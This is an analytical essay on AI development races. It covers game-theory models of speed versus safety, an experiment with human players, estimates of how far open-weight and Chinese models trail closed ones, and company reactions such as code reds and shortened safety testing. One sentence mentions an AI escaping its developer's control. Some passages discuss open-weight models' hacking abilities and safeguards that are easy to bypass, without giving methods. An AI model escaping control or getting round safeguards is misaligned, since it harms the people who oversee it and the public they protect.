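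Teams choose how cautious to be based on the lead they believe exists, so a mistaken belief that the race is close is enough to raise the chance of disaster, even when the technology is no more dangerous and the true lead is unchanged. For example, if the true lead is 0.2 but both teams think it is 0.1, the leader's safety halves, and with an enmity of 0.5 the chance of disaster rises from 60 to 80 per cent.

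Much of the danger also comes from the teams' inability to make binding promises. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can expect a payoff of 0.2 from the race and the follower 0.1. If the leader could bind itself to perfect safety, the follower would overtake it with a safety level of almost 0.9 and could expect about 0.9. The leader would lose the race but could still expect about 0.45, more than twice what it gets by winning. The chance of disaster would fall from 80 per cent to about 10 per cent. The leader gains from this promise because it benefits from its rival's success. At an enmity of 1 it would get nothing from that success and would rather race.

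The formula makes some strong assumptions. It assumes that each unit of safety always reduces speed by one unit, whereas in practice a company may win customers by making its models more reliable. It also assumes that there is only one prize, and that a team that comes second gains only from the winner's success. Finally, it assumes that a disaster is never worse for a team than the victory of a rival it hates completely. Someone who thinks that a disaster could kill everyone, and that a rival's victory would be only very unpleasant, should use a lower value of *e*, and the model then predicts more caution.

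### Releasing too early, or waiting too long

Armstrong and colleagues leave out testing. A company can learn whether its product is safe by testing it before release or by watching a rival's product fail. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two companies that can each release a product now or test it first and release it later. If they release at the same time, they split the market equally. If one releases early and its product is safe, it keeps more than half of the market after the other releases.

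Suppose a safe product earns 100 per period for a company that has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs it 450 in damages. Each product has an independent 20 per cent chance of being unsafe, and testing finds every fault. Releasing without testing would lose an average of 10 in the first period (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 450 = −10), so two companies maximising their combined profit would test. Whether competing companies test depends on how much of the market an early release secures, as the paper's formulas show.

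| One company's total expected profit | Early company keeps 75% | Early company keeps 65% | Early company keeps 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both test first | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| It releases now, the rival tests | 54 | 47.6 | 41.2 |
| It tests, the rival releases now | 32 | 38.4 | 44.8 |
| Both release now | 43 | 43 | 43 |

At 75 per cent this is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and both companies release untested products. At 55 per cent both test, whatever each expects the other to do. At 65 per cent it is a Stag Hunt, in which a company tests if it expects its rival to test and otherwise releases. Choi and colleagues call a premature release in the Stag Hunt a race to the bottom driven by FOMO, the fear of missing out. This is perhaps the purest case of fear of falling behind in any of these models, since neither company would gain by releasing first and each releases early only because it expects the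 other to.

The 65 per cent case worsens into a Prisoner's Dilemma if both companies use the same methods, so that their products are either both safe or both unsafe. Being early only helps against a rival whose product also works, and a company with a safe product is more likely to face such a rival when the products are similar.

Competition can also make companies more cautious. Suppose two companies have identical products with a 28 per cent chance of being unsafe, and testing finds only about 71 per cent of unsafe products. A company that releases first keeps 65 per cent of the market. If both release now, each can expect to gain 9, compared with 4.5 if both test. But if one waits while its rival releases, it learns from the rival's release whether its own product is safe. It can then expect to gain 25.2, while the rival can expect to lose 7.2. Each would prefer the other to take the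 risk of releasing first, so both test, and release later if they find no fault.

That is a problem for the companies, which would earn more if both released straight away, but not necessarily for anyone else. Damages may cover only part of the harm an unsafe product does, and Choi and colleagues find that when the harm is large, society usually does best if neither company releases early.

Their companies can also withdraw an unsafe product after one period and prevent further harm. This assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. It is much less reasonable for an open-weight model, which the developer cannot recall, or for an AI that has escaped its developer's control. If withdrawal were impossible, an early release would be riskier for both the company and the public.

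### More competitors

Armstrong and colleagues mostly agree with the common guess that more competitors mean less caution. They assume each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and some maximum. The best team's average lead over the second best is then a third of the maximum with two teams but only a sixth with five, so the leader in a larger field can usually take fewer precautions without falling behind.

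With a maximum capability of 1 and an enmity of 0.5, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams can reduce the danger only if teams know just their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With a maximum capability of 5, the chance of disaster is about 3 per cent for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five. Only weak teams take risks in this situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

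In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. When a fixed amount of resources is split among more companies, they shift some of it from safety to speed. Once the market is large enough, the companies in the model race towards AGI even though they would expect to lose by reaching it. This is the same trap as in the previous section's example of the two companies that both invest, since each may expect to do even worse if it stays out while the others race.

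Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the effect. He models the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its compute to use to make models more capable. Going slower reduces the danger because it gives safety researchers more time to learn.

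Gan asks how much danger a month's delay would have to remove before a laboratory accepted it. If one rule covers the whole industry, everyone slows down together and nobody loses ground. The only cost is getting the profits a month later, which he sets at 0.25 per cent, so any month that removes more danger than that is worth taking. A laboratory that decides for itself has two further reasons to hurry. With three laboratories, slowing down alone removes only a third of the danger that a joint delay would, so the requirement triples to 0.75 per cent. The laboratory also becomes less likely to win the commercial prize. In general, the requirement is

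*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *N* is the number of laboratories, *r* is the monthly cost of waiting, κ is how strongly a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to gain. Gan's values are *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25 per cent, κ = 7.5 per cent and π = 0.5, which give 0.75 + 7.5 = 8.25 per cent. A competing laboratory therefore refuses any delay that removes less than 33 times as much danger as the industry would require under a common rule.

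| | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 69 months | 6% |
| Two competing laboratories | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three competing laboratories | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five competing laboratories | 14.6 months | 81% |

These numbers are less like forecasts than they appear. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose κ so that three laboratories would race at that speed. The model therefore can't show that real laboratories are racing because of the prize, only that if the danger were that high and they raced anyway, a large prize for being first would have to be part of the reason. Gan attributes about 65 per cent of the extra risk from racing to the contest for the prize, or 44 per cent if he instead assumes that racing carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe.

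The benefit of going slowly is also an assumption. If safety researchers learned nothing from extra time, delay would only prolong the danger, and even the common rule would not slow anyone down.

Requiring more safety work without limiting speed reduces the danger only partly. In Gan's main scenario, the laboratories spend 5 per cent of their compute on safety. Raising this to 25 per cent for all of them cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 54 per cent. But the laboratories respond to the lower danger by racing harder, and put all their remaining compute into capability research. Restraint by a single laboratory achieves much less than a common rule, because the others slow down only partly.

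### What rivals know about each other

In Armstrong and colleagues' table, the safest teams are those that know nothing about anyone's capability. A team that knows it is just ahead or just behind has a strong reason to cut corners. They call this an information hazard, meaning knowledge that people would be better off without. But the table also shows that at low enmity, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own, so secrecy isn't always the better policy.

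Fudenberg and Koh study a different piece of information: whether a rival has stopped. In their model, each of two companies keeps advancing until it decides to stop for good. Only pushing the most advanced technology further is dangerous, so once both companies stop, they can keep earning money from what they have already built.

A company compares the percentage by which another step would raise its profits with the chance that the step would end everything. Early on, the gain is larger than the risk, so the company continues whatever its rival does. Once the risk exceeds the gain, each company would like to stop if the other did. If each can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past this point, because the first to stop knows that its rival will notice and stop too.

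Competing companies may go much further in development than they would without rivalry. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a company whose share of the profits didn't depend on beating its rival would stop after about 1 unit of development. With a moderately strong contest, the latest stopping point is about 3.5 units.

If companies are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, the first to stop makes no progress while its rival advances and the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, both may race until a disaster occurs. In another of the paper's examples, this can happen if a company takes more than 15 units of time, on average, to learn that its rival has stopped. Disaster occurs after 1 unit on average if they continue, so their monitoring would have to be very poor.

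But faster monitoring can backfire if a company suspects that its rival will never stop. Two companies might agree to stop on the same day, but each can quietly carry on until it has proof that the other has stopped. The sooner the proof arrives, the less a company loses by waiting for it, and if both wait, neither stops. In an example with very little trust, cutting the average delay below about 2.3 units makes an agreement to stop together collapse. Monitoring becomes good enough for a company to risk stopping first only when the delay falls below about 0.6.

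These companies, like the teams in *Racing to the Precipice*, know exactly how dangerous their choices are and agree about it. Real developers disagree widely about the danger, and a company that thought its rival's fears were silly would have less reason to stop when the rival did. The model also has only two companies, with identical prospects. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race to AGI, makes the same simplification and lists it as a limitation, since other companies and smaller states may be racing too.

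Gan considers a more drastic kind of openness, in which every laboratory publishes its discoveries about capability immediately. No laboratory could then get ahead, and each one's research would advance everyone's models and increase everyone's danger, so no laboratory would have a reason to go faster than under a common rule. This is surprising because people usually worry that open publication speeds up AI. The result depends on publication being complete and immediate, but Gan notes that real laboratories keep some research private and publish the rest late. He also notes that foreign rivals, which his model leaves out, can read the published research.

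### People playing the game

Models show how calculating competitors would act, but real people may act differently. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited volunteers online and paired them, with each person playing a company in a technology race. Their main analysis covers 338 people.

Each round, players chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in that round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. But a winner who had played Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the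 group, for someone who always played Unsafe, and half that for someone who played it half the time.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Players analysed | Share of choices that were Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

Players in the 90 per cent group chose Unsafe more than half the time, and no less often than players who faced a maximum risk of 60 per cent, even though this reduced their expected earnings. Over nine rounds, the expected length of a race, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 points each, while two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 7.

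Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that the 90 per cent group would be more careful than the 60 per cent group, and that people's general taste for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, would affect how they played. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people copied each other. A player whose opponent had just chosen Unsafe had roughly twice the odds of choosing it next.

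The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people reckless, is weaker. In one version of the analysis, players who were further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, with a p-value of 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. In a version that leaves out each player's opening move, the p-value is 0.113. The pattern also appears only among players who had chosen Safe in the previous round. Among those who had just chosen Unsafe, the players in front were, if anything, more likely to choose it again. The experiment therefore doesn't prove the title's claim. It gives better, though still exploratory, support for the idea that recklessness spreads from one competitor to another.

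A setback in this game also hurt only the player who had taken the risk. In most of the models, one competitor's carelessness endangers every competitor, and the experiment doesn't show whether people would be more or less careful under those conditions. The stakes were a couple of pounds, and no player had shareholders or voters to answer to.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports on the same race with AI models as the players, and extends it to more than two companies. The models followed more extreme policies than the people had and varied less, so they would be poor substitutes for human volunteers in such experiments.

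## How large the gaps are, and how they are misjudged

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leading team takes fewer precautions when it believes its rival is closer. Real companies and governments have to estimate that distance, and careful people can estimate that the same Chinese model is anywhere from two to eight months behind.

### Turning a score into months

To measure a gap in months, an analyst gives both competitors' models the same tests, picks a score, and counts the time between when the leader first reached that score and when the follower did.

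*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap with an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 337, and Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. The first closed model on public sale to reach that level was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September. That was 64 days earlier, so the best open-weight model was about two months behind.

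The choice of dates matters more than it seems. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Moonshot launched the model on its own service about eleven days before it published the weights. Using the launch date gives a gap of 53 days. Counting up to 3 December, when Raschka published, gives 93. A gap measured up to today grows daily until the follower releases something better, so someone who reads "two months" in November and "three months" in December may think the leader has sped up when only the date of measurement has changed.

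Anthropic had advanced further by then, and its Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. But the gap would still be 93 days if Fable 5.2 had scored 340 or 500, because it measures the time since the leader first reached the follower's current score. It doesn't predict how long the follower will need to catch up with the leader's latest model.

Because leaders' scores rise in jumps, a small difference in score can also mean a large difference in time. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scores 323, only 14 points below Kimi. The closed leader passed 323 on 9 June with Claude Fable 5, so on 3 December Ergo was 177 days behind, 84 days more than Kimi.

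Some analysts try to measure ability more directly. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, treats models like students sitting an exam. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI then estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties by finding the values that best fit the results, counting five fields (hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics) equally. On its scale, a model with 200 more points has three times the odds of solving a given task. In spring 2026 DeepSeek V4 Pro had about 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were roughly twelve times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time. CAISI also expresses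 this gap as eight months, because DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

The length of the tasks a model can finish is another possible yardstick. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times people on a range of tasks and finds how long a task can be before a model fails half the time. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the makers of the Firefox browser estimate from METR's data that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, and that the best closed models handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open ones do. The lag is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings:

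5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months.

If the leader can manage a twelve-hour job, the follower can manage one of about seven hours. The gap hardly matters to anyone whose jobs take less than seven hours.

### Recent estimates

Other measurements come from Epoch AI, which has an index combining many tests and a separate version for cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI in October 2026, uses the cybersecurity version. In July, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran its own hacking tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

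| Source | What it compares | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Open-weight and closed models, length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| CAISI | Chinese and American models, general ability | Spring 2026 | 8 months |
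| UK AISI | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

Most of these figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, although people often quote them as the gap between China and the United States. The two comparisons produce similar results only because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. There are exceptions to this pattern, since Ergo is open and American, and Alibaba keeps some of its models closed.

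It is hard to say whether the gap is growing. Epoch AI's average gap was three months for January 2023 to October 2025 and four months in early 2026. In hacking, UK AISI found that the gap had narrowed from between 6 and 10 months through most of 2025. In December 2026 it tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on new simulated networks and found it comparable to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a model from June. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap has broadly held. A constant gap is still a concern, because open-weight models are now about as good at breaking into networks as the best closed models were in the summer.

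Forecasts differ even more than measurements. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, suggested in the spring that the gap might be widening because American companies use AI to speed up work on their next models. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models might end up as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. That may happen, but every recent estimate in the table is lower.

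Predictions that open models would catch up have done badly. In mid-2026, Dborin extended the trend on one index in *Prediction* and forecast that they would do so on 3 December 2026. On that date, Raschka found a gap of 93 days.

The ranking of American companies can change within weeks. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported on 23 October that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place on Epoch AI's index, and that Google was closer to the frontier than at any time since February. Less than three weeks later, Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record.

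### One model, six gaps

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in method. For example, after DeepSeek released DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, several groups judged how far behind it was. CFR quotes the company's own technical paper, while *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks 324 open models, uses an index from Artificial Analysis.

| Who judged | What they used | How far behind |
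|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Scores on tests that DeepSeek chose and reported | About 2 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | A general index | 2.2 months |
| DeepSeek, quoted by CFR | Its own judgement | 3–6 months |
| UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| UK AISI | An attack on a simulated company network | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | Nine tests in five fields | About 8 months |

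CAISI's two rows differ mainly because they include different tests. On mathematics problems from a 2025 competition, DeepSeek's model scored 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. The models were also close on a well-known set of science questions (90 and 96 per cent). The gaps were much larger on PortBench, an unpublished test CAISI wrote in which models translate programs from one programming language to another (44 and 78 per cent), and on difficult hacking puzzles (32 and 71 per cent).

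One reason is that some tests have become too easy for the best models. A model can't score above 100 per cent, so once the leader gets nearly everything right, the follower seems to catch up even if the leader keeps improving. Testers then replace those tests, which makes old and new scores hard to compare. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* records two new versions of the company's main index in one week of September 2026. Raschka avoided this problem by using a separate index designed for comparisons over time.

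Developers can also train towards tests they have seen. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers may tune their models more aggressively for public tests, and warns that its own estimate of the gap is therefore probably too low. However, outsiders can't check whether the questions on private tests are any good.

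Even the treatment of ties affects the estimated gap between open-weight and closed models. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as having caught up if the closed model is not clearly better, allowing for statistical error. If it required the open-weight model to have the higher score, its estimate would rise from four months to six.

A single figure for general ability can also hide a serious weakness. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out in July 2026, but a defender who knew only that would have had little idea what to expect from it in a cyberattack. In their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI and CAISI tested it on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. It did not exploit any of them well enough to run code of its own choosing, while the best American models did so for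 20 on average. Kimi K3 did complete UK AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the best American models.

### What outsiders can't see

All these comparisons use models that testers can access, and companies don't always release their best ones. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations, which used it to find flaws in their software. A comparison limited to publicly available models would have left it out and underestimated the lead.

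Secrecy does not always make the leader's advantage look smaller than it is. If two companies each keep a model to themselves for three months before releasing it, the gap between the releases is the same as the gap between the laboratories. The release dates give the wrong gap only if one company waits longer than the other. Outsiders rarely know how long either has waited, so they have to guess, much as the CIA had to guess at the number of Soviet missiles before it had satellite photographs of the launch sites.

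Followers sometimes hide ability as well. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot deliberately reduced that model's skill at writing programs that exploit software flaws before releasing it. A low hacking score could therefore reflect the company's caution rather than its engineers' limits. UK AISI also says it made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models it tested, so it may have underestimated them slightly.

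Distillation raises a different problem, because a model trained on a leading model's answers may do well on a test even if its developer couldn't produce the next advance. The score reflects real ability, and a customer need not care where that ability came from. But a government would learn little from the score about what China could do if it lost access to American models. Cutting off distillation would widen the gap later if it explains much of a follower's progress, but might hardly change the gap if, as Chan believes, it explains only a little.

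Many of those who estimate these gaps have a stake in the answer. An American executive can tell investors that foreign rivals are far behind and tell Congress that they are dangerously close. DeepSeek gains customers by appearing close to the leaders, though it estimated that it was further behind than its own published scores implied. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which administers the controls on chips and wants them to work. CAISI took some precautions against bias, such as choosing its tests before it saw the results and reproducing one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it had set up the model correctly.

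A source with an interest in a claim can still be right. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) warned that GLM-5.3, released five months after Mythos Preview, could also build complete attacks by itself, and that attackers could easily get around its safeguards. They published the study on the website of Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and the warning suits Anthropic because it keeps its models closed. But CAISI and Barry independently found that GLM-5.3 was better at hacking than any other open-weight model.

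Dramatic estimates also spread more widely than qualified ones such as "between three and eight months, depending on the test." According to Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), the story that China will surely catch up spreads more widely than the complicated truth because it is simple.

### Chips, prices and users

The United States has received about seven times as much AI computing power as China since 2022, a much larger gap than the one between their models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give a doubling time of nine months for new capacity worldwide. If China's total grew at that rate, it would reach the present American level in a little over two years, but the American total would also have grown by then.

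Chinese developers have nevertheless stayed within months of the frontier by training good models with much less computation. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores 148.2 on Epoch AI's index, close to the 150.0 of GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about eleven times as much computation to train, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. A follower can use methods that other developers have found, and may distil those developers' models, so matching an old result ordinarily takes less computation than getting it first. But developers also need chips for experiments and for serving customers, so the shortage may hurt China more in these areas than one would infer from its test scores.

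How widely people in a country use AI does not track its chip supply or its models' test scores. In the Microsoft ranking described earlier, the share of people who use AI is more than twice as high in the United Arab Emirates as in the United States, though the Emirates makes none of the leading models. A country could also close its gap in models and still have few people using them.

China may not be trying to win on test scores. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that constraints on the industry and Beijing's policy have led Chinese developers to pursue other kinds of progress. Prices are some of the best evidence for this. UK AISI found that, on tasks both models could solve every time, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at advertised prices and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 28 cents. CAISI found a smaller advantage when it compared DeepSeek's model with GPT-5.4 mini,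 a cheaper American model of similar ability. DeepSeek's was less expensive on five of seven tests, by up to 53 per cent, but cost 41 per cent more on one of the others.

Low prices and open weights fit the aim that Chan attributes to Chinese policymakers, which is to spread AI through the economy. They also fit a simpler explanation, which is that a company with the second-best product usually has to charge less, and one without enough chips to serve the world's customers loses little by letting them run the model themselves. Some Chinese developers also seem to want to build the most capable models, so their aims may differ from those of the government that relies on them. Moonshot, for example, gave Kimi K3.1 Pro much more training by trial and error than its predecessor, and filled most of the launch announcement with test results.

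### The DeepSeek shock of January 2025

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model, on 26 December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. A reasoning model writes out its working at length before it answers. OpenAI had shown the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024. Users could download R1's weights for free and see its working, whereas OpenAI charged for o1 and hid most of its working.

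A figure of about $5.6 million startled people most, and many of them took it to be the whole cost of R1. It came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, in which the company counted 2.788 million hours of work by Nvidia H800 chips and assumed a rent of $2 an hour, which makes $5.576 million. That covered V3's final training. DeepSeek stated plainly in the report that the figure left out earlier research and experiments, and it also excluded salaries and R1's additional training. Commentators nonetheless compared this estimate for one training run with the billions that American companies were spending on entire data centres.

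The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", referring to the first of the satellites that set off American fears of a missile gap. President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that R1 was impressive and that OpenAI would deliver much better models and bring some releases forward.

Amodei was less alarmed. He wrote that month that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older and had cost less to train, but that the difference in cost was far smaller than people were claiming. Costs had been falling quickly for everyone, and he thought DeepSeek was roughly on trend. He thought R1 had come so close because reasoning models were new, and several companies could make good ones before the cost of improving them rose. He was a competitor and used the episode to argue for stronger export controls,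 but later measurements mostly support his account of the gap.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* puts V3 level with Claude 3 Opus, which is 9.8 months older. The research firm SemiAnalysis compares V3 with a newer model, GPT-4o, from May 2024, and gives V3 a score of 94.1 and GPT-4o a score of 95.5. According to Raschka, R1 was 130 days behind when it was released. Although these comparisons use different tests, they suggest that in less than four weeks DeepSeek went from at least seven months behind to about four months behind.

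So people had good reason to think China was catching up, but not that it had caught up. According to *How far behind are open models?*, the gap between open and closed models was smallest around the time of R1, so it was already growing again while governments and companies were still reacting. By November 2025, CAISI judged that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had replaced DeepSeek's models as the best in China, and it was still behind the leading American models.

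## What companies do when they think they are behind

After DeepSeek released R1, Altman promised to bring some of OpenAI's releases forward. Companies often do this when they think a rival is catching up. They also move staff between projects, spend more, and hire people away from their rivals. Some shorten their safety tests or loosen the rules they set for themselves. Anthropic argues that competition can also lead companies to copy each other's precautions.

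### Code reds

In Silicon Valley, a "code red" is an order from a company's leaders to drop less urgent work and deal with a threat. Google had declared one by late December 2022, about three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022) relays a New York Times report that Google feared people would use ChatGPT instead of its search engine.

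Google was behind in releasing a chatbot, even though its own researchers had invented the transformer, the neural network design behind modern large language models. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that in a different world Google would probably have launched its own chatbot a few months later. He said the chatbot still had many problems and Google had not reached the point where "people would've been okay with Google putting out that product". He seems to have thought that the public would forgive less from Google than from a start-up, but waiting protected Google's reputation only until another company released a chatbot.

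The New York Times later saw a company presentation about Google's planned changes. According to its article, carried by the Khaleej Times, Google had set up a review process called the "Green Lane" to push the employees who check that products are fair and ethical to approve AI more quickly. Teams building AI would also find ways to review their own work, and Google would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take. The presentation is direct evidence that Google decided to accept more risk after a rival got ahead.

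It is harder to show that the change did any harm. When Google released its Gemini model widely in early 2024, the image generator drew Vikings and Nazis as black, and that spring Google's AI recommended glue as a pizza topping. Longer testing might have caught the glue recommendation. The images are less clearly a result of haste, because *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) traces them to an attempt to make the model produce fewer toxic pictures. Google apparently hadn't tested that precaution enough.

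By the end of 2025, OpenAI was the company worried about falling behind. On 1 December, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a code red in a memo to staff. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that he called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT. He put off work on advertising, shopping features and, to a lesser extent, AI agents. OpenAI planned to keep this up for eight weeks.

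OpenAI was still well ahead in users. ChatGPT had more than 800 million a week, while Gemini had 650 million a month, an easier measure because it includes people who open the app only once a month. In November, ChatGPT's website had 5.84 billion visits and Gemini's had 1.35 billion. But Gemini's visits had grown by 14.3 per cent since October, while ChatGPT's had fallen. If Gemini had kept growing at that rate and ChatGPT had stayed level, Gemini would have caught up in about eleven months. One month's growth is a poor basis for a forecast, but it helps explain why OpenAI was worried despite having four times as many visits. The declining states Copeland describes have the same reason to act while they are still ahead.

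Altman's motives are less clear. "You just don't let any competitor get oxygen," he has said, which could reflect fear or a desire for the whole market. A former OpenAI researcher gave a more fearful account, telling Kahn and colleagues that if Google's models became better than OpenAI's, developers would stop paying OpenAI for access, and that if Google also gave Gemini away, ordinary subscribers might leave too.

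OpenAI released its GPT-5.2 model less than two weeks after the memo. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, told reporters that the model had been in the works for months and that its timing was not directly related to the code red, though the extra resources had helped. She was probably right, because two weeks is far too short to build a frontier model from nothing. The code red more clearly affected the projects Altman postponed, several of which OpenAI was counting on for revenue. Altman's promise after R1 is better evidence that fear brings releases forward. OpenAI had code reds over DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude before the one over Gemini.

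### Money and people

One response is to spend more. Under the unequal-loss rule, the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026 could make sense even if a good deal of it is wasted. But the size of the budgets doesn't prove that the companies are spending out of fear. A company that expected revenue to grow as fast as OpenAI's and Anthropic's did that year would want more data centres even if it had no rivals.

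OpenAI had less choice than these four. In December 2025 it was counting on raising another $100 billion, more than ten times what it expected ChatGPT to bring in that year, while Google could pay for its AI out of its other businesses. Investors are less likely to invest that much in a company they expect Google to overtake, so a company that depends on outside money can fall behind because investors think it is already doing so.

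Companies also try to catch up by hiring. By late 2025, dozens of OpenAI's top researchers had left for two newer rivals, according to Goldman. One was Thinking Machines, the company of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. The other was Meta's new Superintelligence Labs, led by Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data company Scale AI. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that top engineers attract offers of eight or nine figures and that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000.

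This bidding has something in common with the railway to Seistan. If Meta hires ten researchers from OpenAI and OpenAI replaces them with ten from Google, the industry has the same number of researchers as before and a larger wage bill. But researchers take what they know with them, which helps companies that are behind catch up. A smaller lead can mean less caution, so hiring away a leader's staff could make AI more dangerous even if nobody works any faster.

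Firms that use AI but don't develop it may also fear falling behind, but sales figures are a poor guide to how many do. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that use of its models had grown elevenfold in a year among technology companies, eightfold in healthcare and sevenfold in manufacturing. As Kahn and colleagues point out, it did not say how many customers it had in each industry or what they paid. Its sales would also grow whether firms bought AI to save money or to avoid losing business to competitors. Suppose an AI system costs a firm $60,000 a year. If it saves the firm $100,000, the firm should buy it whatever its competitors do. If it saves only $40,000, the firm should buy it only if it would otherwise lose more than $20,000 of business to competitors that have it. In that case, every firm in the industry might buy the system and end up $20,000 worse off than if none had bought it.

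### Less time for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing time from months to days (summarised in Chivers, 2025, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*). According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. Some OpenAI researchers said the company no longer tested rigorously for dangers such as its models helping people make biological weapons.

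The comparison with GPT-4 somewhat exaggerates the change. By 2025 OpenAI could improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and it could hardly spend six months testing each small improvement. OpenAI gave this explanation in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published four days after Chivers's article. It also said it had built automated tests to keep up with the faster releases, and that experts would still do slower "deep dives".

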